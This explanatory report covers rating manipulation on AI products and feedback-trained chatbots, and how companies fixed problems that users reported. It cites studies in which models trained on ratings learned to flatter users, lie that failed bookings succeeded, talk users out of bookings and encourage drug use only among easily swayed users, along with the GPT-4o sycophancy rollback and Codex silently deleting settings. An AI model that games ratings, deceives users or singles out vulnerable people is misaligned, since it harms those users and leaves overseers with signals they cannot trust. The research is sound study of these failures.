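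A manipulated ranking misleads the people who read it. Research has shown that malicious ratings can also alter the behaviour of models that developers train on user feedback.

### Making votes more expensive

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack from the number of accounts and votes it needs. Leaving out the cost of preparation, their formula is

(N/m) × a + N × v

where N is the number of votes, m is the number each account may cast, a is the price of an account and v is the price of casting a vote. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an account with a verified phone number costs $3 a month and a vote costs five cents of somebody's time. At those prices, 3,000 votes from one account would cost $153. With a limit of 20 votes per account, the attacker needs 150 accounts and pays $600.

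Account checks raise a, rate limits lower m, and CAPTCHAs raise v. These measures work mainly against one person pretending to be many, and do little to stop the subscribers of a Telegram channel, who already have their own accounts and need to cast only one vote each.

These defences also discourage honest voters. Phone checks exclude people without a suitable number, and Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a leaderboard differently once they can no longer do so anonymously. If a login requirement halves the honest votes on the answer at the start of this section, from 20 to 10, a group needs three downvotes instead of six to push it below the threshold. A rate limit affects the most active users most, and they may supply much of the useful feedback.

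A platform can also compare each person's votes with the usual pattern and investigate people whose votes differ. Huang and colleagues tested a version that would wrongly flag 1% of honest users, or 10,000 people on a site with a million honest users. Careful attackers can imitate ordinary voters. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores makes imitation harder, but it also makes the leaderboard less accurate for everyone.

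Inviting users at random to rate answers limits the influence of organised groups of real people as well as fake accounts. Suppose a product with a million users invites 500 of them to rate an answer, and an organised group has 1,000 members. On average, 0.5 members would be invited. Even if every invited member replies and only one in ten of the other invited users does, the group would supply about 1% of the replies on average. Selvam and colleagues calculate that inviting 1% of users would multiply the number of accounts an attacker needs by 100, raising the cost per note from about $30 to about $3,000. However, the platform has to interrupt people and wait for enough of them to answer.

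### Limiting what each voter can change

Another approach is to accept that some votes will be hostile and limit the damage they can do. Using the median reduces the effect of exaggerated ratings, but a few extra votes can still move it a long way when there are not many others.

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Youssef Allouah and colleagues designed a method for cases in which each person rates only a few of many items. One of its building blocks is a median that starts at a neutral score of zero and moves only as votes arrive. If xᵢ is the i-th rating, the result is the value of s that minimises

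s²/(2L) + Σ|s − xᵢ|

No single vote can move the score s by more than L. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as +1, a thumbs-down as −1, and L is 0.05. Eighteen thumbs-ups and two thumbs-downs give a score of 0.8, and six hostile downvotes reduce it to 0.5. With L at 0.01, the same six votes move the score by only 0.06, from 0.16 to 0.10. But an answer then needs at least 50 more thumbs-ups than thumbs-downs to reach 0.5, and hardly any answer could get that many at the voting rates of most AI products. Lowering L therefore limits the influence of a few hostile voters, but it also makes the score slower to reflect what a few honest voters have noticed.

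The method also adjusts for people who use rating scales differently, which matters when no two people have rated the same set of items. But it treats a sincere new user and a new fake account alike, so a group that can add enough accounts will still get the result it wants.

In a 2007 paper, Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed the influence limiter to deal with new accounts. Each new rater starts with very little influence and gains more only by improving the system's predictions. The system checks each prediction against the rating the person later gives. Raters who make predictions worse lose influence. An attacker therefore has to improve predictions before doing harm, and there is a fixed limit on the total damage a given number of fake accounts can do.

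As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose a new account counts for 0.01 of a vote, and its weight doubles with each useful rating until it reaches one vote. A thousand new accounts together have the weight of ten votes, and an honest newcomer needs seven useful ratings to get a full vote. Starting accounts at 0.001 cuts the thousand accounts' combined weight tenfold, to one vote, and the newcomer needs ten useful ratings, three more than before.

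Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that any system that limits the harm from n fake accounts to an amount c must discard useful information from every honest rater, and that the minimum loss grows with the logarithm of n/c. This loss is tolerable on a film site where people rate hundreds of films, but chatbot users vote so rarely that many would never have their votes count fully.

Leaderboards can also give less weight to results that are easy to manipulate. When Fleisig and colleagues reduced the weight of wins by low-ranked models, the largest gain from one form of manipulation fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain across models rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

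### Weighting raters by their record

The Community Notes formula adjusts for raters' viewpoint and leniency, then gives every remaining rater the same influence on a note's helpfulness score. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) adds a number for each rater that measures how closely their ratings follow note quality after adjusting for viewpoint. Its formula multiplies the note's helpfulness by this number, so raters who respond strongly to quality have more influence than those who vote at random or purely on politics.

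The researchers tested the change on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On busy notes, the changed formula needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the ordinary one to reach the same accuracy. They also simulated groups of existing raters who attacked good notes from the other political side. The attacked notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less than under the ordinary formula, depending on the size of the groups, so most of the attacks' effect remained.

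X has no list of notes' true quality, so the researchers measured the savings in ratings by comparing each formula's early scores with its own later ones. A formula that settled quickly on the wrong answer would do well on this test, so they also used artificial data for which they knew the right answers. On that data, the new formula came closer to the truth at every share of bad raters from zero to 50%.

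The weights are most reliable for people who submit many ratings. When the researchers split each person's ratings into two random halves and estimated the weight from each, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings and only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. The method would have little data for a product whose users submit few ratings.

### The cost to newcomers and dissenters

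A platform has to give new raters some weight before it knows anything about them. Goyal and colleagues start them at the ordinary weight, which treats honest newcomers fairly but gives new fake accounts the same influence. Resnick and Sami start them near zero, which protects the system but gives honest newcomers almost no influence. This matters for oversight because a fault may affect people who have just started using a product, such as patients with a new diagnosis.

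Rewarding raters for agreeing with the final result can discourage dissent, because it gives them a reason to vote as they expect others to vote. In September 2022, X made contributors' right to write notes depend on such agreement. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Controversial subjects attracted relatively fewer notes. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their political alignment with the notes fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

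Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. But people could also have become fairer to notes from the other side, which is what Community Notes is meant to encourage. Other changes at the time could also have played a part, as Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and the programme opened to a wider public soon afterwards. The researchers found a larger shift among people who had joined before the new rule than among those who joined just after it, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

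They propose trusting people who rate consistently, even if they often disagree with the majority. The system would first adjust for each person's usual leniency and viewpoint, then give more weight to people whose adjusted ratings varied least. This method predicted unseen ratings better than X's did. But Goyal and colleagues tested a similar kind of weighting and found that it gave the most influence to ideologically extreme raters, because strict partisans are easy to predict. Predicting ratings accurately is therefore a poor test of whether a system trusts the right people.

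Goyal and colleagues' own weights showed little political bias. They averaged 0.98 for raters on one side and 1.01 for those on the other, and were only weakly related to how extreme a rater was. But the weights still depend on agreement with what other raters eventually conclude about quality. Someone who repeatedly spots errors that everyone else misses would lose influence, even though they may be the company's most useful rater.

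### How to tell a brigade from a justified outcry

A sudden rise in downvotes can come from an organised campaign or from many people finding the same fault. Some organised campaigns are justified. For example, patients who notice a dangerous answer may well ask others in their support group to report it.

The pattern of votes alone can't show whether a group has manipulated the ratings. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, first measure how far an item's ratings depart from their usual distribution, without looking at who cast them. They then check whether the same accounts keep appearing where the ratings look abnormal. Unusual ratings and very active accounts can each have innocent causes, but repeated overlap between them is more suspicious.

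The researchers planted artificial manipulators among historical Amazon reviews and compared them with ordinary accounts that had been equally active on the same products. A manipulator received the higher suspicion score 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be good enough to choose accounts for investigation, but it is far too weak for automatic bans. The method can't catch a group that acts only once or uses new accounts each time. It would suit cases where a channel repeatedly sends the same followers to downvote notes, but it might also flag a patient group that repeatedly reports real errors.

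The games shop Steam treats organised reviews differently depending on what they are about. In 2017 its owner, Valve, responded to "review bombing", in which many players post negative reviews in a short time, by adding a graph of reviews over time. Buyers could then see whether a low score reflected a long-standing problem or a brief surge of complaints. Since 2019, Valve has used software to detect unusual bursts of reviews, which staff then investigate. If staff decide the complaints are unrelated to the game, Steam leaves the reviews visible but excludes every review from that period from the game's score. Users can choose to see a score that includes them.

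Valve used this rule in April 2019, when players posted negative reviews of older *Borderlands* games because the next one would first appear in a rival shop. Under the rule, Valve doesn't have to prove who organised the reviews, but honest reviews from the same period also stop counting. The rule also depends on Valve's view of what is relevant. Valve decided to treat complaints about copy-protection software as off-topic, although that software can affect whether a customer can play.

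Some review bombs work as oversight. In May 2024, players posted more than 200,000 negative reviews of *Helldivers 2* after Sony announced that PC players would have to link a PlayStation account. Sony dropped the requirement within days. It could learn little from the reviews about whether the game was fun, but it learned that customers found the decision unacceptable. A rule designed to keep scores accurate could have hidden those reviews.

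An AI company could count complaints as votes separately from investigating them as reports of a fault. During an unusual burst, it could stop downvotes from automatically withdrawing or rerunning an answer, ask a random sample of users to rate the answer, and send the complaints to staff. If the sample rates the answer as highly as before, the burst does not reflect general opinion. The complaints may still identify a real fault that few users can recognise, so staff should test the specific claims. For example, if staff receive a hundred identical complaints that a drug dose is wrong, a pharmacist can check that one claim without knowing who organised them.

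## What happens when a model is trained to earn good ratings?

Ratings can mislead a company even when users vote honestly and independently. A rating records how an answer seemed to the user at the time, which may differ from how much it helped. If the company trains a model on ratings, the model learns to do whatever raises them, including things that don't help users.

### When users rate the better tool lower

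Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues measured this gap at Microsoft Research in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026). They recruited 297 American workers online and had each write two professional briefs with a chatbot's help. For the first brief, about half used an assistant that made them plan before it drafted anything. It asked who the reader was and what the brief should achieve, then offered a choice of approaches, structures and points to consider. The others used an ordinary chat window with the same AI model. Everyone used the ordinary version for the second brief.

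The planning assistant led to better work. A language model graded all 594 briefs on a scale from 1 to 4 and scored the planners' first briefs 0.09 points higher (about 0.3 standard deviations). Human graders, who read a smaller sample, put the difference at 0.44 points. The human and automatic grades agreed only moderately on individual briefs, but both were higher for the planners. The planners also still did better on the second brief. Yet they rated the AI 0.34 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, and reported less control and a heavier mental load.

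A company that chose between the two versions by their helpfulness ratings would have dropped the better one. The workers' ratings may still have been reasonable, since the planners spent 28 minutes on the first brief and the others spent 16, and somebody in a hurry might prefer a slightly worse brief 12 minutes sooner. But the planners couldn't judge well whether the extra time was worth it, because they felt the effort without seeing the brief they would have written otherwise.

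Some of the benefit also appeared after the rating. Three days later, 65% of the planners who answered a follow-up survey remembered the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the other respondents. Only about half the workers answered, so this result is less certain.

Two smaller studies found no link between ratings and benefits. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) followed 110 people who rated an AI's prompts during a gratitude-writing exercise. The share of prompts they liked was not significantly associated with changes in their life satisfaction or mood. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* (2026), students who called ChatGPT's feedback helpful did not write deeper essays the next time. Both studies could easily have missed a weak link because their data varied so little. People liked about 87% of the prompts, and nearly all the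 essays were at the same level of depth.

Criticism may be especially unpopular. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested a system that reviews scientific manuscripts, and users who found it more critical tended to find it less helpful. The correlation was only −0.29, and some of the criticism may have been nitpicking that deserved a low rating.

### How users rate flattery

An answer can also earn a good rating by agreeing with the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot about a real conflict in their lives. They randomly gave each person a chatbot instructed to treat that person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

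People who talked to the agreeable chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. But they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. They described it as fair or objective about as often as the other group described theirs, so many apparently didn't notice the flattery. In the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) add an experiment in which telling some participants that the advice came from a person made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement.

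The chatbot in the comparison group always took the other side, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a reasonable dislike of unfair criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a fairer test, in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the other participants to say that their chosen chatbot had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. A company that trained on this choice would reward chatbots for making people feel understood, and would override the 45% who preferred one of the other two.

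More flattery does not always earn higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model. They left one unchanged, told one to put accuracy before agreement, told one to flatter users mildly, and told one to flatter them strongly. In an automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82% of the time, the default version 60%, the mild flatterer 45% and the strong flatterer 9%.

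The researchers then had 200 people each discuss a topic, such as the four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the accurate version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect and 0.64 for satisfaction. The two flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the default. This suggests that a company's ratings would fall if it made its model less flattering but wouldn't rise if it made the model more so. However, with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a gain of 0.2 points, and training on millions of ratings can exploit even smaller differences.

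Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so they did not show that people prefer wrong answers. Their instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as its willingness to disagree. If users mainly disliked the manner, a developer could recover some of the lost approval by teaching the model to disagree more warmly.

Votes on a real product show a similar pattern. According to *Who's in Charge?*, conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average for all rated conversations. The distortion may not be the cause, because such conversations are often about relationships or health, and people may vote differently on those topics. Some users in the same analysis regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with comments such as "it wasn't me", and a thumbs-up given before the message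 was sent can't reflect that regret.

### Why training widens the gap

Training repeatedly selects the answers that score best, which can turn a small gap between ratings and benefits into a large one. Suppose a model writes four answers to each prompt, and training pushes it towards the one with the highest rating. Each rating is the sum of two qualities, how much the answer helps and how charming it is. If both qualities follow a normal distribution, the best of four answers has a rating about 1.03 standard deviations above average, and the expected gain in benefit is

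1.03 × cov(benefit, rating) / SD(rating)

SD is the standard deviation, and cov is the covariance, which is positive if more beneficial answers tend to get higher ratings. The table gives both gains in standard deviations of benefit.

| How the four answers differ | Gain in rating | Gain in benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Charm varies half as much as benefit | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Charm varies twice as much as benefit | 2.30 | 0.46 |
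| As above, but charming answers tend to help less (correlation −0.6) | 1.66 | −0.13 |

In the second case, users get better answers, but only a fifth of the rise in ratings reflects real improvement. In the third, ratings rise while the answers get worse. The company sees only the ratings, so it would count all three cases as successes.

Which case applies can vary by topic. On a coding question, an answer that doesn't work rarely pleases the user for long. When someone asks for dangerous instructions, the best answer may be a refusal, which few people like.

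### Meta's experiment with heart reactions

Meta tested this kind of training on users of its chatbot, Meta AI, who can hold down a message and add a heart, or "Love" reaction. Han and colleagues chose hearts because their meaning was clear and because they were linked to continued use of the product. If the share of a user's first-day messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These are correlations, and people who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

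The researchers first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of real messages had a heart, so they raised the share in the training data to 10%. Given one message with a heart and one without, the finished model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 chatbot. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, and training favoured the one with the best score. The versions differed only in the weight given to hearts. Two other reward models, both based on expert raters' judgements, had fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

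| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million messages. Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. The scores are based on the Bradley–Terry model, which implies that raters would prefer a typical baseline answer to a moderate one about 52% of the time, and to an aggressive one about 56% of the time.

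The farewells show how a model can learn the wrong lesson from sincere votes. Users often gave a heart as they closed a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both the farewell and the heart came from the conversation ending, but the chatbot learned to say goodbye. The aggressive version sometimes tried to end conversations that the user hadn't finished, and once answered a string of gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

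Farewells probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If the extra messages containing "bye" had the same advantage in earning hearts as those in the training data, they would account for fewer than 30 of the 280 added hearts per million messages. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which the researchers noticed in the answers and confirmed with software that measures sentiment. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. A filter that removed needless goodbyes would therefore have hidden the most obvious sign of the change but left most of the change in place.

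The reward model also had faults that no user would have noticed. It sometimes gave low scores to answers that rightly refused a request, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues had little success filtering such cases out of the training data and relied on the safety model to counteract them. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. The researchers say they largely maintained safety, but violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts.

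The reward model predicted heart reactions very well. The researchers used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions when those versions went live. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. Meta could therefore predict how users would react to a new version before releasing it. Han and colleagues recommend the score as a release check, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

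The forecasts were a little too high for the two versions trained to raise the score. The moderate version's average score was 18% above the baseline, but hearts rose by only 9.7%. The aggressive version's score was 33% above the baseline, and hearts rose by 28%. Chance could explain both gaps, but we would expect gaps in this direction when training exploits a reward model's mistakes.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. With a weighted mix of the two scores, enough predicted hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this, but only for the kinds of helpfulness that the expert raters could recognise.

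### Simulations with users who are easy to sway

Meta combined hearts with other goals. Earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used four simulated settings to test what might happen if a developer trained on user feedback alone. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, other language models played the users and rated its answers, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with the best and worst ratings.

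| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking had failed | Pretend it had succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the dangers |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

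The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking setting, users couldn't see the error message, so even a sensible person might have given the false confirmation a thumbs-up.

Not everyone would reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy simulation with only 2% of users who did. The rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to encourage drug use among the 2% and treat the other 98% properly. It told the two groups apart by background details in the conversation, such as signs that a user depended heavily on the chatbot. It did this even when those details did not describe the users as gullible.

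An average rating can't reveal this kind of targeting, because the users at risk are pleased and everyone else gets good answers. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect it either. When 2% of the users in training were easily swayed, the model scored no worse on these tests than it had before training.

The remedies had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples to the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The model's scores on the public tests still improved, which could have given a developer false confidence.

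The researchers also used a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of them, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The filter removed the obvious lies but missed this subtler tactic, which then earned the highest ratings among the remaining conversations.

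### How realistic were the simulated users?

Because the simulated users behaved as the researchers had instructed, the study shows what training does if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with risky choices was unrealistic, because it assumed users who took the risk would enjoy the result and then rate the chatbot more highly. They argue that the 2% result makes this less important, since the model needs only a few such users to learn from.

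Even 2% may overstate how often a real company would receive such votes. Every conversation in the therapy simulation was about a harmful wish, and every user's reaction was available. If one real conversation in 1,000 is about such a wish, 2% of those users would reward encouragement, and 0.5% of conversations produce a vote, the company would receive one such vote per ten million conversations. A small product might never get one, but a product with a billion conversations would get about 100. A reward model might also learn to favor encouraging harmful wishes indirectly, from the far more common cases in which users reward harmless agreement.

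The models were small, but the largest that the researchers tested, a version of Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, showed the same problem. Commercial developers use more capable models and rarely train on user votes alone. The simulated chatbot read a short description of each user's character, while a commercial chatbot that remembers past conversations may have much richer information.

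Later work with real people supports some of the assumptions. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues confirm that people reward flattery that makes them less willing to repair a relationship. OpenAI thought that a new reward based on thumbs votes had contributed to the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update it withdrew. *Who's in Charge?* reports that a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers still sometimes preferred the answer more likely to distort a user's judgement. A second reward model would therefore be less likely to reliably cancel out the errors of the first. None of this work shows a deployed chatbot learning from votes to single out vulnerable users.

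### What happened when Facebook ranked posts by reactions

Social networks faced these problems before chatbots did. In 2017 Facebook began counting an emoji reaction as five likes when deciding which posts to show people, the *Washington Post* reported in 2021 from leaked company documents. The company treated reactions as a sign of stronger interest because they took more effort than likes. A post with 100 angry reactions and no likes could outrank one with 400 likes.

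Some employees warned that this would favour provocative posts. Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. In 2020, the company reduced the weight of all emoji reactions to one and a half likes. Later that year, it cut the weight of an angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. People then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall.

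An angry-face reaction is ambiguous because the user may be angry at the post itself or at the injustice it describes. Counting more reactions could not have resolved this. Facebook's staff recognised the problem by comparing reactions with separate measures of misinformation and toxicity. Meta's later experience with hearts shows that such measures are still needed with a friendlier emoji.

In an audit of Twitter in early 2023, Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues also compared what people react to with what they say they want. They asked 806 users about the posts the site's algorithm had picked for them and about those in a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured posts with high predicted engagement. Of the political posts it picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and users did not prefer the political posts it had picked.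 When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences instead, the feed contained less anger and hostility. But this ranking may also have strengthened echo chambers, because people tended to prefer posts from their own political side.

A thumbs vote on a chatbot's answer is closer to a stated preference than a click or an angry reaction. That should make it a better guide to what users want, but people still vote in the moment. Even when the sycophancy experiments asked people directly about quality and trust, they gave higher ratings on both when the model agreed with them.

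### Should the same ratings train a model and monitor it?

Users' ratings give developers information they can't easily get elsewhere. Han and colleagues argue that expert raters follow guidelines that may not reflect what ordinary users care about. A cheerful tone can also benefit someone who came to the chatbot for company. In Meta's tests, the moderate version refused 13.8% of harmless requests, compared with 14.9% for the baseline.

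User votes are also technically good enough to train on, although each vote rates a single answer and reward models usually learn from pairs. To measure how much accuracy is lost without pairs, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired comparisons and kept only one answer from each pair, labeled by whether the rater had preferred it. The resulting model was only 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs at predicting which of two answers a rater would prefer.

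Refusing to train on user votes wouldn't remove the underlying problem either, since paid raters can also mistake a persuasive answer for a good one. But Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. It has much more information about the user it is talking to, so it can learn which approach works on which kind of person.

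The main argument for using ratings to monitor a model rather than train it is that training on them makes them less informative. The earlier rule, which reruns a shared answer if at least ten of its first 20 votes are negative, caught 87% of faulty answers when 60% of the votes on them were negative. If training made faulty answers more persuasive but no more accurate, so that only 30% of the votes on them were negative, the same rule would catch 5% of them. Approval would rise and alarms would fall, so the model would seem to have improved.

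Holding back some of the votes doesn't solve this. If a company trains on 90% of its thumbs votes and monitors the model with the other 10%, it can detect whether the reward model has memorised quirks of the training data, but it can't detect flattery, because the users in the 10% like flattery as much as everyone else. The company needs to monitor something that the training signal misses. It could have experts check factual claims, or ask randomly chosen users a week later whether they still thought the advice was good. It would have to keep those results out of training too, or they would gradually become less useful as a check in the same way.

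A company can have the same problem even if it never trains on votes. If it develops four versions of a model and releases the one with the best ratings, it is making the same kind of selection as in the table of benefit and charm, but among whole models instead of single answers. Using ratings only to block a version that users like much less than the current one puts less pressure on the model, because charm beyond what a version needs to pass doesn't improve its chance of release. Even that rule would have blocked the planning assistant at Microsoft if the company had set the limit too tightly.

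A company can still use complaints to improve a model without rewarding it for avoiding them. When a user reports a wrong drug dose, staff can look up the correct one and train the model on the corrected answer. Staff use the complaint to find the error, and the training rewards accuracy. This is slower than feeding votes directly into a reward model, and it works best for errors that somebody can check. For matters of taste, such as how cheerful a chatbot should be, users' approval may be the only standard, and training on it does much less harm.

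## How have ratings and complaints led to fixes in deployed AI products?

Since April 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of several cases in which users objected to a change in an AI product and the company fixed it. The companies acted mainly on written complaints. In the best-known case, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably helped cause the problem.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

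The GPT-4o update of April 2025 combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's usual pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

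The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

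OpenAI explained the failure twice. The first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and mentions thumbs votes as an ordinary part of training. OpenAI did not disclose until the second, on 2 May, that this update had added the votes as an extra reward. It called its diagnosis an early assessment and described no experiment training the same update without that reward. How much the votes contributed is therefore uncertain, although Meta's experiment with heart reactions makes it plausible that they mattered.

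Votes also failed to catch the problem. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and they did, so a rule that withdrew any version with falling approval would have kept this one.

Written complaints can reveal flattery that votes miss, because they describe the fault. People can also compare their experiences in public. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may believe it until they see the chatbot praise other people's plans too. OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up, but neither account gives the number of complaints.

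Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add a trial phase for volunteers and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These changes would mainly keep OpenAI from releasing a model on the strength of good ratings when testers have concerns. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs votes as a reward.

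### Quality complaints about Claude and Codex

Many complaints are about products that seem to have gotten worse. In August 2025, two bugs began to lower the quality of some of Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). One affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its effect grew from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and two other models from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic said that detailed user reports helped it identify and isolate both bugs. The log links to a fuller technical account, which covers three issues.

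OpenAI had a similar problem with Codex, its coding agent. Complaints that Codex had got worse increased around the release of a new model on 15 September 2025. The team saw no obvious decline in performance from its own use or its main product measures, but it assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full-time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found several small causes rather than one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex lost accuracy when it repeatedly summarised a long conversation to save space, which was happening in a growing share of sessions. A bug in fewer than 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

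The engineers missed at least one serious fault. Since 1 October, Codex had been deleting settings that tell other programs where to find shared code libraries, without a warning and before most of its logging had started. On some specialised setups, programs run by Codex fell back on much slower methods. In one benchmark, calculations that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer who posts as johnzfitch, recounts how he traced the cause and reported it with a reproducible test on 8 January 2026. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day. This is the developer's own account, though he quotes release notes that thank him. The fault affected only a subset of users, so OpenAI may still have been right that no single large cause explained the complaints.

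In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three separate changes. The first was a response to some users' reports that the assistant thought for so long that it seemed to freeze. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks.

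Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent after Anthropic lowered a default setting. Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Most people still kept the new default, but not necessarily because they preferred it. In a Hacker News discussion with bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, one user wrote that he hadn't known about the change until his results got much worse, and that he had lost perhaps a day's work. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

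The second change was meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once, but a bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn as well, so it lost the record of why it had made earlier decisions. Anthropic released this change on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April. The third change, on 16 April, instructed the model to write no more than 25 words between uses of its tools. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and it removed the instruction on 20 April.

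The complaints were confusing because each change affected different users at different times. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

Anthropic's early replies to complaints about Claude Code also annoyed customers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the company first implied that nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame. In his first reply on Hacker News, bcherny attributed the complaints mainly to a display change that hid the model's reasoning and to the new default settings. Users then gave him the identifiers of five sessions. He read the sessions and confirmed that these users had already set the effort to high, so the default couldn't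 explain their bad results. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts.

He suspected a feature that lets the model decide how long to think, but Anthropic's final account doesn't list it among the three causes. The transcripts had ruled out one explanation for those sessions without establishing the right one.

### How engineers separate faults from noise

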